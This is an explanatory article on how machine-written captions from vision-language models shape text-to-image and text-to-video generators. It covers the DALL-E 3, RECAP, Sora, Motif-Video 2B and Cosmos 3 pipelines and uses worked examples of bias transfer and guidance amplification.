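# Machine-Written Captions in the Training of Image and Video Generators

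## How captions train an image or video generator

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators, which make pictures or clips from written descriptions, learn how words relate to pictures from very large collections of images or short clips, each paired with text. In the early collections, this was mostly alt text, the words people had put beside images on the web for their own purposes, such as a product name, an advertisement or a joke. Developers now mostly have the text written by a captioner, a vision-language model that takes an image or clip and produces a description. Replacing or supplementing a training set's original text with these descriptions is called recaptioning. OpenAI argued for recaptioning with its image generator DALL-E 3, on the ground that web text leaves out or misstates much of what a picture shows. *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* (Brack, Katakol and colleagues,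 2025) calls recaptioning the de facto standard since then. Video developers work in a similar way. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual pipeline, in which software cuts raw videos into clips of at most 10 to 20 seconds and a vision-language model then describes each clip in detail.

A generator trained on machine-written captions thus learns what the things words describe look like mainly from another model's descriptions. Whether it also picks up that model's habits and judgements depends on what it learns from a caption.

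### What the generator learns

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) treats this as a problem of sampling. Many different pictures of a dog are possible, some more probable than others, and the generator samples one of them. The probability of a picture or clip x in the training data is written p(x), and its probability among the data paired with caption c is written p(x|c). Training aims to produce a single network that can sample from p(x|c) for any caption a user types.

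A training step starts with one picture and its caption. The training program adds random noise to the picture, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to hide almost all of it. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the noise. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of that prediction. When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could be the hidden one, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is an average over all of them, weighted by their probability. The caption rules out some of these pictures, so if it mentions a dog on snow, pictures of beaches drop out of the average.

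To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, and the network removes the noise step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. If the network's predictions were exact and the steps small enough, the finished pictures would follow the distribution p(x|c). Large systems run the whole procedure on a compressed version of the picture, because a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels consists of about three million numbers. The caption is used in the same way.

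The network works on numbers, so a text encoder first turns the caption or prompt into a series of vectors. The encoder is a language model whose weights developers usually freeze. Zheng and colleagues use two encoders, as is common. They use T5-XXL, a general language model, and the text half of CLIP, a model trained to give images and their matching texts similar vectors. The encoder also limits how much of a caption the generator can use. The original Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, takes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the encoder of the open video generator Wan passes on up to 512, according to *Unified Generative Video Compression with Autoregressive and Bidirectional Video Diffusion* (2026).

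### What the captioner can and cannot change

Let q(c|x) be the probability that the captioner, given picture x, writes caption c. The pair of x and c then turns up in training with probability p(x)q(c|x), and Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained generator samples from:

p(x|c) = p(x) q(c|x) / p(c)

Here p(c) is the overall frequency of the caption c, the sum of p(x)q(c|x) over all pictures x. It is the same for every x, so p(x|c) is proportional to p(x)q(c|x). The footage determines p(x), and the captioner determines q(c|x). If the footage is fixed, the pictures that each word produces depend only on the captioner.

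A captioner can change which pictures are paired with which captions, but not the overall distribution of pictures, p(x). Averaging p(x|c) over all captions, each weighted by its frequency p(c), gives p(x) times the sum of q(c|x) over all captions. That sum is 1 because every picture gets some caption, so the result is p(x).

Suppose the footage has 500 clips of men in suits and 500 of women in suits, and the captioner writes "executive" for 40% of the men and 10% of the women.

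| Caption | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Executive" | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Anything else | 300 | 450 | 40% |
| All clips | 500 | 500 | 50% |

A perfect generator given the prompt "executive" shows men 80% of the time, even though the footage is balanced and all 250 people captioned "executive" may well be executives. The prompt does not specify gender, so the 80% is the generator's default, meaning what it shows for an attribute the prompt does not specify. Men make up 40% of the people with other captions, which brings the overall share to half: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%.

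That balance holds only if users type prompts in the same proportions as the training captions, and they have no reason to. If everyone asks for executives, 80% of the people generated are men, and the surplus of women under the other captions never appears. The total is also fixed only if every clip stays in the training set, and some developers discard clips whose captions fail a check. In *CAPE-T2V* (2026), a study of text-to-video training, a second model compared each dense caption (a long one covering subject, background, style, light, motion and camera) with its clip, and 65.98% passed. If a captioner makes more mistakes on crowds than on portraits, such a filter removes a larger share of the crowd clips, so the captioner changes the mix of footage.

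Real training data shows a pattern close to the one in the executive table. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's output for 62 occupations with its training images, whose captions came from the web. Women appeared in 25% of the training images captioned with the word "engineer", but in only 10% of the images generated from a prompt for an engineer. The prompt contained no gender word. Among the training images whose captions also contained none, the share of women was 10%, compared with 40% where the caption did contain one. The generator had therefore reproduced the imbalance in the training images whose captions resembled its prompt, rather than exaggerating it.

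Across all occupations, generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the gap fell to 0.68 points. Part of that agreement is trivial, since more than half of the captions state the person's gender. But the gap was still only 2.05 points among captions without a gender word, which is good evidence that the ideal relation roughly describes a real generator when prompt and caption match.

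### Dropped captions and guidance

Pictures sampled faithfully from p(x|c) often match their prompts only loosely, so nearly all systems add a correction. Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the usual one in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program replaces the caption with an empty marker for a random share of the samples, so that one network learns to predict both with and without a caption. Ho and Salimans found that dropping 10% or 20% of the captions worked about equally well and that dropping 50% was consistently worse. Brack and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues drop 10%. Because the program picks these samples at random, the captionless part of training covers the footage in its original proportions, whatever the captioner wrote.

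At generation the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with the empty marker, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = captionless prediction + w × (captioned prediction − captionless prediction)

When the guidance scale w is 1, this is the ordinary captioned prediction. Holderrieth and Erives remark that almost every AI-made image or video in circulation relied heavily on a scale of 4 or more. Stronger guidance makes the output less varied. In Ho and Salimans's tests on a standard set of labelled photographs, a little guidance brought the output statistically closer to the real photographs. Strong guidance left it much further from them than no guidance did, although the individual pictures looked sharper and more typical of their label.

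Guidance also magnifies any bias in the captioner's word choice. It steers towards a distribution proportional to p(x)q(c|x)^w, which raises the captioner's factor, q(c|x), to the power of the guidance scale w. In the example, a man in a suit is four times as likely as a woman in a suit to get the word "executive", so the odds of a man are 4 to 1 at w = 1, 16 to 1 at w = 2 and 256 to 1 at w = 4, which is more than 99% men. Real samplers do not match this distribution exactly, so the figures indicate the direction of the effect but do not forecast its size. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, report the same direction in real generators, where the larger group's share grows as the scale rises. They also prove that the proportions in the target distribution stay constant if the guidance signal has the same distribution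 in every group. In the example, that would mean the captioner was as likely to write "executive" for women as for men.

Other settings besides guidance also affect a generator's output after training. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and varied the sampling procedure, including how much fresh noise it adds. These changes could strengthen or weaken a bias learned from the data. If a generator's output is more skewed than its captions, the extra skew may therefore come from the sampler.

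### Where real generators depart from the ideal

The formula describes the case of unlimited data and a perfect fit. Long captions rarely repeat, and if a caption occurs only once in the training set, p(x|c), taken literally, would put all its probability on the one picture paired with it. A useful generator has to pool similar captions, and how it does so depends on the network and the text encoder as well as the captioner. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), a technical handbook, notes that guidance works best when many samples share one label and is harder with complex, non-repeating conditions such as captions.

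The text encoder has associations from the text it was trained on before it processed any captions. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that process the prompt with a large language model and a standing instruction called a system prompt. Removing the system prompt reduced gender associations in the encoded text, before image generation began. The encoder could in principle associate "executive" with men even if the captioner used the word equally for men and women. To attribute a skew to the captioner, an experimenter has to hold both the encoder and the footage fixed.

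A generator is trained only to remove noise, and a small network cannot learn everything that would help it do so. Brack and colleagues suggest that noisy captions lead such a network to learn more about the general look of the pictures, while rich captions lead it to learn more about which words match which things, so the two compete for limited capacity. They base this interpretation on results from one fairly small architecture, and they expect the problem to be smaller in larger models. They also found that the gender balance of a generator's output did not strictly follow that of its captions.

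A generator's output also suffers when prompts are unlike its training captions. Brack and colleagues' generator, trained on captions that described everything, often produced generic grey backgrounds when given very short prompts. Smaller differences in wording change the output too. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

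### Habits, framings and norms

Transfer here means a change in the generator's output that comes from how the captioner describes things, with the training footage held fixed. Different kinds of things might transfer, and evidence that one kind does is not evidence that another does.

Descriptive habits concern a caption's form and choice of content, such as its length, the order in which it describes things and which attributes it mentions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues warn that letter case, a full stop at the end, typical length or a fixed opening such as "a" or "an" can become biases of the generator. By the formula, a perfectly uniform habit should carry no information about pictures. If every caption ends in a full stop, the full stop does not make q(c|x) higher for one picture than for another. The harm comes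 when a user omits the full stop and the prompt no longer resembles anything in training. Selective mention, by contrast, does carry information. If a captioner mentions the weather only when it rains, sunny scenes get captions that don't mention weather, and a prompt that doesn't mention it then produces sunshine more often than it occurs in the footage as a whole.

Framings are wordings that interpret or evaluate a scene beyond what is visible. In Betker and colleagues' paper, the short machine caption for a photograph of a bathtub describes the tub as white and modern, while the long one mentions a "luxurious bathroom" and a "serene and relaxing ambiance". Captioners differ in how much framing they add. For the same photograph of a small bird, one of the models that Brack and colleagues used described plumage, perch and beak, and another added that the scene was tranquil. Some prompts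 discourage framing. *Unified Generative Video Compression*, for example, uses a prompt that tells the captioner to be objective and write a factual paragraph of 80 to 150 words. A generator can learn a framing only if the captioner applies it selectively. It would learn nothing about serenity if every bathroom were captioned "serene", but if the captioner used the word only for pale, uncluttered, expensive rooms, the generator would learn that "serene" means rooms like those.

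The norms behind such choices are judgements about what is good, what is normal and what one does not mention. Captions seldom state them, so the evidence for them is in patterns across many captions. In the web captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied, 68% of the female mechanics had a caption that stated their gender, compared with 30% of the male mechanics. People wrote those captions, but a captioner that learned from similar text could well keep the pattern. With equal numbers of female and male mechanics, 32% of the women and 70% of the men would have captions with no gender word. By the formula, the plain prompt "a mechanic" would then give about 31% women.

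If a captioner never mentions wheelchairs, the generator still trains on clips that show them, under captions such as "a man in a park", and will occasionally generate one for a prompt that doesn't mention it. When a user types "wheelchair", however, the generator can rely only on what the text encoder and the neighbouring words supply, because no training caption linked the word to a picture.

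## DALL-E 3: training on machine-written captions

Before DALL-E 3, image generators often ignored words in a prompt or applied a description to the wrong object. Betker and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that the training captions were the cause. People who write alt text for web images tend to name the main subject and leave out background objects, such as the sink in a kitchen. They also tend to omit the position, number, colour and size of objects, and any writing in the picture. As a result, many training images show sinks, but few of their captions mention them. Some alt text also describes the image incorrectly.

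Google had already used machine-written captions for part of the training data of its generator Parti. Betker and colleagues built a captioner specifically to caption training images and measured how its captions affected the generators trained on them.

### The captioner and its two styles

The captioner is a language model that also receives a picture. It predicts a caption one token at a time, and training adjusts it to maximise

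L(t, i) = Σ log P(t_j | earlier tokens, F(i))

Here t_j is the j-th token of caption t, the sum runs over all tokens, and F(i) is a compressed numerical description of picture i. Feeding in every pixel would be very inefficient, so Betker and colleagues used CLIP's image vectors for F(i). They trained the captioner jointly on the language-modelling objective above and CLIP's objective of matching pictures to texts. The resulting captioner was good but still had some of the faults of alt text, including a tendency to leave out details.

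OpenAI fine-tuned two versions of the captioner, giving each a further round of training on a small set of examples. One was trained on captions that described only the main subject, and it produced the "short synthetic captions". The other was trained on long captions that also covered surroundings, background, visible writing, style and colour. It produced the "descriptive synthetic captions", which are dense captions in the sense used here. OpenAI ran both versions on every image in the training set. Betker and colleagues do not say who wrote the fine-tuning examples, which shaped the style of all the synthetic captions.

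The paper prints the captions of three pictures side by side. For the bathtub, the alt text is a retailer's notice, "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". The short caption names only the tub and a wooden floor. The descriptive caption has 75 words and adds three pendant lights, a large window and a potted plant, all of which a viewer could check. It also uses language that resembles a furniture catalogue's, including "luxurious", "serene", "a touch of sophistication" for the lights and "a statement piece" for the tub.

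The other two descriptive captions also contain framings. A quilt has "a vintage feel", and gravel under a jar of rhubarb gives the picture "a rustic feel". None of the three short captions describes a mood. OpenAI chose these examples, so we can't infer from them how common such language was in the whole training set. The captioner also made mistakes, since its short caption identifies the jar's contents as rhubarb liqueur and its descriptive caption identifies them as pieces of rhubarb waiting to be pickled.

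### The experiments

To compare caption types, Betker and colleagues trained three identical generators on the same images. One used only the original captions, another used 95% short synthetic captions and the last used 95% descriptive ones. Each trained for 500,000 steps with 2,048 images per step, or about a billion images counting repeats. The researchers then generated 50,000 images from each model, using captions from an evaluation set as prompts, and calculated a CLIP score for each image:

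CLIP score = 100 × cosine similarity of the image vector and the text vector

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A public version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, produced both vectors.

Both generators trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than the one trained on original text when scored against original captions, and much better when scored against descriptive captions. Betker and colleagues concluded that synthetic captions had no downside, though later studies have found drawbacks to dense captions.

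OpenAI then trained four generators on blends containing 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions, with original captions making up the rest. It dropped the 65% blend midway because it was far behind on every evaluation. Among the other three, a larger synthetic share always gave a higher CLIP score, but the differences were small, as the scale of the published chart covers only 0.7 points. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used 95% synthetic and 5% original captions. The paper reports no run with synthetic captions alone, so it doesn't show what the 5% of original captions contributed.

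### What a CLIP score can show

The three generators in the first experiment differed only in their training captions, so the differences in their scores are good evidence that captions affect a generator's output when the training images stay the same. The comparison on original captions is more convincing, because the baseline came last even with prompts in the style of its training captions. On descriptive captions, the advantage went to the generators trained on machine-written captions, because the same captioner had also written the test prompts.

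The score does not show which of the captioner's habits the generator learned. Suppose a prompt asks for a luxurious bathroom, and the generator has learned to draw the kind of room the captioner called luxurious. If CLIP associates similar rooms with the word, the score rises, just as it might when the generator correctly draws the lamps a prompt describes. To test whether the generator picked up the captioner's habits, one could give all three generators a plain prompt such as "a bathroom" and count how many of the results look expensive, but Betker and colleagues report no such test.

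CLIP scores also barely fall when a generator puts an object in the wrong place, such as a dog on the wrong side of a sofa. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, tested the text encoder of ViT-B/32, the CLIP version OpenAI used. When they changed one spatial relation in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath", the new text vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.992 with the old one. The figure for a colour change was 0.943, although a colour change sometimes altered several sentences. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, had ten CLIP-type encoders choose between a photograph and its mirror image, given a caption that specified left or right. All ten performed at about chance level.

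CLIP scores can also miss invented details. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to check machine captions and found that 17% to 20% of the objects named were not in the picture. They concluded that CLIP scores alone may be inadequate when errors are subtle and infrequent. CLIP's text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, and the bathtub caption, with its punctuation, already exceeds that limit.

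### RECAP, a parallel study at Google

Segalis, Valevski and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, developed nearly the same method at the same time and named it RECAP. They collected a short and a more detailed human caption for each of 100 pictures and fine-tuned Google's captioner PaLI on these captions. They then used PaLI to caption 10 million web photographs and continued training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the photographs with their new captions. As a control, they trained another generator for the same number of steps on the same photographs with the original alt text.

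Human raters judged whether the generated pictures followed their prompts. On prompts from a standard set of everyday scenes, the original Stable Diffusion succeeded 29.25% of the time and the RECAP version 48.06%. The control reached 33.4%, so most of the improvement came from the new captions rather than the extra training. This is stronger evidence for recaptioning than OpenAI's CLIP scores, because people judged the results.

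The published examples also suggest that the captioner picked up the raters' phrasing. One rater wrote of a car that "it is placed near the car shed", and the fine-tuned captioner wrote of a motorcycle that "it is placed on a black background". Before fine-tuning, PaLI had written "a motorcycle with a black background". This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates how a few people's wording could spread through 10 million captions.

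### The warning about hidden habits

Betker and colleagues warned that a captioner's patterns in letter case, full stops and caption length could affect the generator, because diffusion models tend to overfit to regularities in their training text. For instance, if every training caption begins with a space, the generator will not work properly with prompts that lack one. A captioner could have many such patterns that are hard to detect but "will become biases of our text-to-image model". Their examples all concern the form of captions. The warning is a prediction based on how these models generally behave, and the paper does not include an experiment that traces a particular pattern into generated pictures.

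OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of human-written and synthetic captions. Each time the training program samples an image, it randomly selects either the original or the synthetic caption, with fixed probabilities. The original captions vary as human writing does, which should keep the generator from depending on the captioner's exact format.

However, the researchers judged the blends by CLIP score, which does not detect most of the habits that worried them. The blend with the least human text scored highest. OpenAI also had GPT-4 expand short prompts into long descriptions, which made the prompts more like the synthetic captions.

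A small share of human text does little to correct a skew in how the captioner uses a word. Take the earlier example of equal numbers of men and women in suits, and suppose that human authors write "executive" for 25% of each group. The share of men among the pictures captioned "executive" then depends on the blend:

| Synthetic captions | Men called "executive" | Women called "executive" | Share of men |
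|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| 95% | 39.25% | 10.75% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 65% |

Human text helps more with words that the captioner never writes, because it is the only source of those words. If 5% of the captions in a run of a billion samples are human-written, that is about 50 million captions, which may be plenty for a common object but very little for a rare plant. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used an even split of human and synthetic captions because they feared that synthetic captions could make the generator forget concepts outside the captioner's knowledge (*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2024).

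### Two weaknesses traced to the captioner

Betker and colleagues attribute two of DALL-E 3's weaknesses to its captioner. One is that the model places objects unreliably when a prompt uses phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" or "behind". They explain this by saying that the captioner is itself unreliable at stating where things are.

The other concerns specific names. The captioner often invented a genus and species for botanical drawings, even when the correct name was written in the picture. With birds, it either invented the species or left it out. DALL-E 3 in turn was unreliable when a prompt asked for a particular species, and the paper shows a failed attempt at the plant *Arum dioscoridis*. In a similar case from RECAP's examples, the motorcycle picture is labeled a Ducati in the alt text and a Benelli in the new short caption, while the new long caption gives no make.

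Both explanations fit the formula for p(x|c). If the captioner writes "on the left" equally often whether the dog is on the left or the right, the phrase carries no information about the dog's position. Likewise, if it uses one arum's name for many different arums, the generator learns to associate the name with all of them.

The formula also shows that occasional caption errors would not explain persistent failure. Suppose the dog is on each side equally often and the captioner gets the side right 80% of the time. An ideal generator would then be right 80% of the time without guidance, and about 94% of the time at a guidance scale of 2, which squares the odds. For failure to persist, the captioner would have to be close to guessing or mention placement very rarely, or some other component would have to fail as well.

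CLIP's image vectors may explain why the captioner guessed. An encoder like CLIP's first computes a grid of features for different parts of the picture, then pools them into one vector. On cluttered photographs, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could recover left and right from the grid with 72% to 75% accuracy, but no better than chance from the pooled vector. If OpenAI's captioner received only a pooled vector, it may have had little information about placement. Betker and colleagues do not specify whether it received the pooled vector or the grid.

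### How strong the evidence is

The paper shows that the captioner and the generator had the same weaknesses. It does not establish that the captioner caused the generator's weaknesses, because it gives no error rates for the captioner and reports no generator trained on captions from a better one. DALL-E 3 scored 0.43 for object position on GenEval, a test of prompt following, while DALL-E 2 scored 0.10. This comparison does not establish the cause either, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, and Betker and colleagues warn against crediting the captions alone.

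Later experiments support part of their explanation. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 trained two otherwise matching generators, one on original web captions and one on an even mix of original and machine captions. The mix raised the success rate for object position from 6.5% to 18%. This suggests that DALL-E 3's poor placement was an older problem that recaptioning only partly solved.

Captions that mention the placement of objects more often can help further. In *Getting it Right*, Chatterjee, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues (2024) found the word "left" in only 0.27% of the captions in a web dataset. They had a captioner describe spatial relations and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a mix of these and general captions, which raised its score on a spatial test from 0.151 to 0.184. Human checkers judged only about two thirds of the sampled caption sentences correct, so the generator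 learned something about placement despite many caption errors. In *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset*, Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2024) also added explicit spatial relations to captions and gained up to 9 points on a different spatial test.

The text encoder is another possible explanation for errors in placement. In one comparison by Chatterjee and colleagues, the spatial score was 0.161 with the encoder frozen and 0.178 when the encoder was trained too, so a good part of the gain depended on changing the encoder. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang, Fan and Pan, 2026) examined T5-XXL, the encoder used in DALL-E 3's experimental generators, in small generators trained from scratch. These were trained on pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions that always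 gave the right arrangement. They learned the task almost perfectly with T5, so the encoder did not make placement impossible to learn. But adding a single filler word to the prompt made accuracy collapse, so correct captions might not be enough in a real system. Betker and colleagues suspected T5 of causing a different fault, the misspelled writing in DALL-E 3's pictures.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, ran the kind of comparison that the DALL-E 3 paper lacks. They captioned the same images with five vision-language models and trained a generator on each set. The choice of captioner substantially affected scores on general tests of prompt following. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of placement words or species names. A direct test would change only the accuracy of the placement words and keep the images, the encoder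 and the rest of each caption fixed.

The evidence on species is thinner. *CapsFusion* (2023) reports a similar loss in models that write about pictures. Models trained on synthetic captions produced generic concepts, while those trained on web text could name specific things. This supports the idea that machine captions remove names, but these models were not image generators. Species are also difficult because many differ only in small details. *TaxaDiffusion* (2025) presents a generator built for species and shows examples in which competing generators failed to produce the correct one. An accurate picture of *Arum dioscoridis* may require better captions, but the generator also needs enough correctly named pictures of the plant to learn from.

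## Sora and the video generators that followed

OpenAI applied the DALL-E 3 captioning method to its video generator Sora, which it presented in February 2024. The technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), covers captions in one short passage. OpenAI first trained a "highly descriptive captioner model" and then used it to write captions for every video in the training set. According to OpenAI, these captions made the generated videos match their prompts more closely and improved their overall quality. Like DALL-E 3, Sora used GPT to expand short user prompts.

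The report omits model and implementation details, including which model the captioner was built on, who wrote its training examples, how long its captions were and how OpenAI cut videos into clips. It also does not state whether OpenAI kept any of the original text in the training mix, as it did with 5% for DALL-E 3. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. It trained a version of Sora on square-cropped videos to show that cropping harms composition, but it reports no version trained on different captions. Measurements are available only from later, more open projects.

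### What captioning adds for video

A photograph's caption describes a single moment, but a video clip's caption also has to cover what moves, the order of events and what the camera does.

The order of events is hard to caption because it may be the only difference between two clips. A clip of a man sitting down, played backwards, shows a man standing up with exactly the same frames. If a captioner confuses the two, the generator can't learn the difference from its captions. OpenAI suspected that the same kind of captioning error caused DALL-E 3's trouble with left and right.

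Camera movement is easily confused with movement in the scene. A cyclist who moves across the screen may be riding past a still camera or standing still while the camera turns. *VidaForge* (2026), an open pipeline for preparing video training data, therefore uses a separate model to label pans, zooms and steadiness, and gives the captioner these labels together with the frames.

Captioners usually receive a sample of still frames instead of the full video, so with the same number of frames, a longer clip shows motion in less detail. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) ran a captioner on the same recordings in overlapping windows of several lengths. An 8-second window at four frames per second contains 32 frames, and so does a 64-second window at one frame every two seconds. The short window shows individual movements, while the long one shows the activity they belong to but can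 miss a quick gesture between frames. The captioner first listed only what happened, and a later stage inferred the purpose of the actions.

Where a clip begins and ends limits what its caption can describe. If a cut falls between a footballer's kick and the goal, neither clip shows the kick leading to the goal, so an accurate caption of either clip can't connect them. Most pipelines cut at changes of shot, which keeps each clip visually continuous but breaks up stories. *SmartDirector* (2026), a generator for scenes with several shots, partly reverses this step. A vision-language model regroups neighbouring shots that share a scene and storyline, and each group gets one caption for the whole story and one for each shot.

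### From raw footage to training: Motif-Video 2B

In April 2026, Motif Technologies published *Motif-Video 2B*, a detailed account of a complete pipeline. The paper describes a generator with two billion parameters, trained on fewer than 10 million clips. The footage, both real and synthetic, came from Motif's own web crawl and from public datasets.

The first steps clean and cut the footage. Software removes broken files and near-duplicates, crops black bars and fixed overlays such as channel logos, and detects scene changes. Motif set the scene detector to err toward cutting too often, then rejoined neighbouring pieces that looked alike. It discarded clips shorter than two seconds. Other programs score brightness, aesthetic appeal, technical quality and motion, and the motion filter removes nearly static or very jerky clips.

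The captioner is Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a vision-language model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It receives evenly spaced frames from a clip and returns captions and tags in one response, in a fixed format with named fields. The prompt asks it to describe, in this order:

1. the camera's shot type, angle and motion
2. the subjects
3. their actions
4. the environment
5. lighting and colour
6. any text on screen

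The prompt for Motif's captioner forbids claims that the visible frames do not support, frame-by-frame narration, and subjective comments on quality, smoothness or atmosphere. Motif does not report how often the captioner followed these rules. The format also includes a quality tag, so the captioner still judges quality, but outside the caption.

Each clip gets three captions from the same response. The long one has 150 to 250 words, the short one is a single sentence of 15 to 25 words, and the truncated one is the opening sentence of the long caption. Text-to-video training samples the long caption 50% of the time, the short one 30% and the truncated one 20%. Motif wanted the training text to resemble the shorter prompts people type, and expected the variation to reduce overfitting to the captioner's phrasing. Captions of several lengths are common. In *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026),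 for example, a smaller Qwen model writes a long, a medium and a short caption in one pass.

Such variants should make a generator less dependent on caption length. They do much less to reduce its dependence on the captioner's word choice, because the same model wrote all three. If the captioner uses "executive" more often for men, it probably does so in the short caption too. Motif also took all its captions from Qwen, while DALL-E 3 kept a small share of human text.

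The only check of the captions that Motif describes is of their format. If a response does not parse correctly, the captioner tries again. The clips and captions then go into training, which starts with small pictures and ends with 720p videos (1280 by 736 pixels).

Captions can have less influence on a video at high resolution. In Motif's generator, a five-second clip at 720p (121 frames) takes up roughly 110,000 tokens, while the text takes up at most 512. Motif noticed that videos followed the finer details of prompts less well after the move to 720p, and it added a component that processes only the text. The effect of a captioner's wording on a video may therefore depend partly on the generator's design.

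Motif's finished model scored 83.76% on VBench, an automated test that combines 16 measures of video quality and prompt following. Alibaba's much larger Wan2.1 scored 83.69%, but human raters who compared videos without knowing their source preferred Wan2.1. Neither result isolates the effect of the captions, because Motif did not train a version on different captions.

### When the captioner also selects the footage

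The captioner's tags determined which clips Motif used and at which stage:

| Tag | Effect on the training footage |
|---|---|
| Nudity or other unsuitable content, watermark, black borders | Clip removed |
| Several scenes, time-lapse | Clip removed |
| Low quality | Clip excluded at 480p and above |
| Style, subject | Used to balance the mix at 720p and in fine-tuning |
| Dynamic action | Required for videos in the final fine-tuning at 720p |

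A captioner can't change the overall distribution of pictures, p(x), while every clip stays in the training set, but here the tags remove some clips. Let s(x) be the probability that clip x receives tags that keep it in the set. The training footage then follows

p′(x) = p(x) s(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all clips that survive. A perfect generator now averages out to p′(x) over all captions instead of p(x). The distribution for a single caption becomes

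p′(x|c) ∝ p(x) q(c, keep|x)

where q(c, keep|x) is the probability that the captioner both writes caption c and gives tags that keep the clip. The two belong in one term because they come from the same response. If the captioner mistakes a marble statue for a naked person, the error would have affected the caption, but the tag removes the clip before anyone can train on it.

Suppose a collection contains 500 harmless clips of women swimming and 500 of men, and the captioner wrongly tags 20% of the women's clips and 4% of the men's as nudity. Removing the tagged clips leaves 400 of women and 480 of men, so women's share falls from 50% to 45.5%. Even if every remaining clip has the caption "a person swims in a pool", a generator that perfectly matches its training data will show women 45.5% of the time for that caption. Rewriting the captions would not restore the removed clips. These error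 rates are invented, and Motif's description of its pipeline gives none for the real tags.

The quality tag could have a similar effect. If a captioner marks phone footage as low quality more often than studio footage, high-resolution training will include fewer ordinary homes and streets. Balancing by subject can counteract a skew only between categories that the tags distinguish. For example, balancing a "people" category can keep the share of people constant while the kinds of people change.

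Motif also tested intermediate versions of the generator, identified the subjects they generated worst and added more clips of those subjects. In the resulting fine-tuning set, people dominated the images, while the videos shifted towards transport, sports and animals.

An experiment with *VidaForge* shows that filtering clips for quality can also change the mix of content in a dataset. The experiment split 716,000 clips into those that passed a set of quality and duplicate filters and those that failed. The two groups concentrated in different regions of a map that placed clips with similar content close together. The filters did not use the captioner's tags, but selecting clips by those tags could easily have the same effect.

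The developers then trained a small Wan model from scratch on different selections of clips, using the same number of training steps each time. One pass over a mixed set of about 580,000 clips gave an average VBench score of 60.64. Two passes over about 290,000 selected clips gave 59.74, and two passes over a random half of the mixed set gave 59.48. Filtering helped slightly when the sets were the same size, but the full mixed set scored highest. The models were still too early in training to produce coherent videos consistently, so the result may not hold for long training runs.

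In a pipeline like Motif's, replacing the captioner changes both the captions and the clips. Changes that come through the tags are not transfer, because the footage changes too. *VidaForge* keeps the rejected clips and can change the captions without changing the videos, so the effects of captions and clips can be separated.

### Checking the captions at NVIDIA

NVIDIA divides the work differently in *Cosmos 3* (2026), a family of models for robotics, driving and other physical tasks. Separate vision-language models sort images and videos into 47 categories and flag faults such as watermarks or split screens. Two other models write the captions, one for images and one for videos. The choice of captioning model therefore need not affect which footage is used, although the tagging models' tendencies still can. The first stage of training uses 767 million images and 347.7 million clips, a much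 larger scale than Motif's.

NVIDIA made both captioners by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on structured examples. The captions have named fields for subjects, background, lighting, aesthetics and cinematography, and video captions also have fields for motion and interactions. NVIDIA adopted this format for all its data after finding that free-form captions were usually accurate but left out important details of complex scenes.

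NVIDIA compared caption formats by measuring precision and recall on a set of difficult images and videos. Precision is the share of a caption's statements that are true of the image or video. To measure it, a vision-language model split each caption into single claims and checked each claim against the image or video. Recall is the share of relevant attributes that the caption mentions. To measure it, a language model checked the caption for each fact on a list curated by people. NVIDIA reports that the structured format raised recall significantly and kept precision high.

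The recall measure is better grounded because people decided what the captions should contain, whereas the precision check depends on a second model that may make the same mistakes as the captioner. Neither measure is designed to detect framing. A captioner could score well on both and still call every expensive room "elegant", if the checking model accepted the word. Both measures evaluate the captioner on a test set and, unlike the filter in *CAPE-T2V*, do not screen the training captions.

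The structured format affects how people use the finished generator. *CosmosAlign* (2026) adapted a Cosmos 3 model to predict traffic video, training it on captions in the structured format that the model "natively expects" and using a language model to write prompts in the same format. OpenAI had warned of this kind of dependence on the format of the training captions with DALL-E 3, though Cosmos 3's format was a deliberate choice that users could learn about.

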